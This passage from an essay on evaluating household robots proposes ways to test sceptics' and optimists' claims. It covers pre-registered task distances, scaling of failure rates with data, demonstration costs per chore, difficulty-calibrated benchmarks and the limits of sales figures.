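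They should also rank the tasks by distance from the training data before the trials, so that nobody can redefine "near" afterwards. If success rates didn't fall as the agreed distance increased, premise 2 would be doubtful.

The answer may depend on what is unfamiliar. Given π0.5's results in new homes, sceptics have a stronger case about unfamiliar tasks than about unfamiliar places.

The claim that demonstrations overstate robots' abilities is partly about what viewers infer from them. To test it, researchers could show people a company's video and ask how often the robot would succeed in their own homes. Outsiders would then repeat the task in similar homes and compare the robot's success rate with the guesses. If viewers guessed 90% and the robot managed 50%, the video overstated its ability, even if all the footage was genuine. A guess of 40% would mean viewers had already discounted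 what they saw. Physical Intelligence had a 52% success rate on its Humanoid Olympics tasks, but each video showed a success, which suggests how such a test might turn out.

One dependable household robot built with current methods would refute the claim that such methods can never produce one. Failures can't refute the optimists as decisively, but they can be strong evidence against expecting success soon.

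The two sides would first have to agree on what "current methods" means. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip sensors that can feel a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. If a robot with such sensors learned to light a match, sceptics could call touch a new method, and optimists could reply that it only adds better data to the old one. Training the same model with and without touch would be more informative. If only the version with touch succeeded, Brooks would be right that video lacks something essential, but a robot could still learn it, as the optimists claim.

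### The slope and the price of a new task

The forecast in premise 3 depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as data grows. Suppose a robot fails 44% of the time, as Figure's did, and its maker wants to reduce this to 1%. The maker would need about 44 times as much data if each doubling of the data halved the failure rate, but about 130,000 times as much if each doubling reduced the rate by only a fifth. After the hundredfold increase in data that Figure plans, the robot would fail 0.4% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

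Nobody has published measurements of how fast failures on real household chores fall as training data grows. Toyota's researchers found that performance on simulated tasks improved smoothly as they added pretraining data, with no obvious limit. This makes forecasts more reasonable, but the researchers measured partial progress because the robots completed too few tasks to compare success rates. A better study would repeat the outsiders' test with models trained on 1, 4, 16 and 64 times as much data. If failures kept falling fast enough to make a 1% failure rate affordable, sceptics would have to revise their position. If the two models trained on the most data did equally well, optimists would have to explain why another fourfold increase would help.

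The human effort each new task requires is easier to measure. If each of RoboColosseum's 100 demonstrations per task took one minute, an operator could record 20 chores in about 33 hours. But those demonstrations came from the place where the robot would work, and few buyers would accept that much recording in their own home. Rivière and Denain point out that owners wouldn't want to retrain a robot every time they bought new pots or moved the furniture.

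Pretraining reduces the amount of data a robot needs to learn a new task. Toyota's pretrained models needed a third to a fifth as much data for a task as models trained from scratch. In one experiment, a pretrained model learned to set a breakfast table better with 15% of the demonstrations than one trained from scratch did with all of them. To show whether the amount keeps falling, a company could publish the number of demonstrations its robot needed to reach 90% success on its tenth, hundredth and thousandth chore. If the number approached zero, so that a few spoken instructions were enough, sceptics would no longer have reason to worry about endless training. If it stayed around 100, the robot would still be learning each chore as a separate skill.

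### Whether the bar keeps moving

Optimists complain that whenever a robot does something supposedly impossible, sceptics choose a harder task. This is partly true, since Holson soon replaced his first list of household challenges with a harder one, though he also admitted his mistakes. Setting a new test is fair if the person acknowledges what the old one showed. Optimists change their standards too. Huang, for example, announced that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics had come when robots still couldn't wash dishes.

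Dated predictions would make it harder for anyone to dispute the results afterwards. Musk estimates that Optimus will be able to wash a dirty plate by a deadline between November 2027 and May 2028. That is nearly precise enough, but he doesn't specify how often the robot must succeed, or in whose kitchen. Adding "in at least 90% of attempts, across 100 kitchens chosen by outsiders" would leave little room for argument.

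The tasks themselves have to change, because developers can train on any fixed list. The difficulty, though, should stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues use a formula that could help:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a task's difficulty. Both are estimated from the results and the evaluators' difficulty ratings. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. Organisers could include human beginners in the same calculation. Beginners in 2028 will be about as good at housework as beginners in 2026, so organisers could use their scores to tell whether the new tasks were harder or the robots had improved.

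### Whether sales are a better test

Some people would instead settle the question by looking at what customers buy. This has advantages, since customers spend their own money and don't care whether a robot's skills count as generalization.

However, narrow machines can sell well, as with commercial towel folding. Rivière and Denain estimate that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market. They also think many people would buy a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at around $20,000. Such a robot could still fail at nearly one chore in ten, so strong sales would show that it was useful without refuting premise 2. Weak sales would also be hard to interpret, since buyers might object to the price or to a stranger looking through the cameras.

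The success rate in customers' homes can mislead as well. Owners soon learn which chores their robot does badly and stop asking for them. Suppose an owner asks for 100 chores in the first month, and the robot completes 60. By the sixth month, the owner asks for only 50, all of a kind the robot usually completes, and it completes 48. Its success rate has risen from 60% to 96%, although it does less work and may have learned nothing.

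Companies could avoid this problem by publishing more than sales figures. The most useful additions would be how many different chores owners requested in their first month, how many of those the robot finished without a remote operator, and how many owners still used it for the same range of chores a year later.
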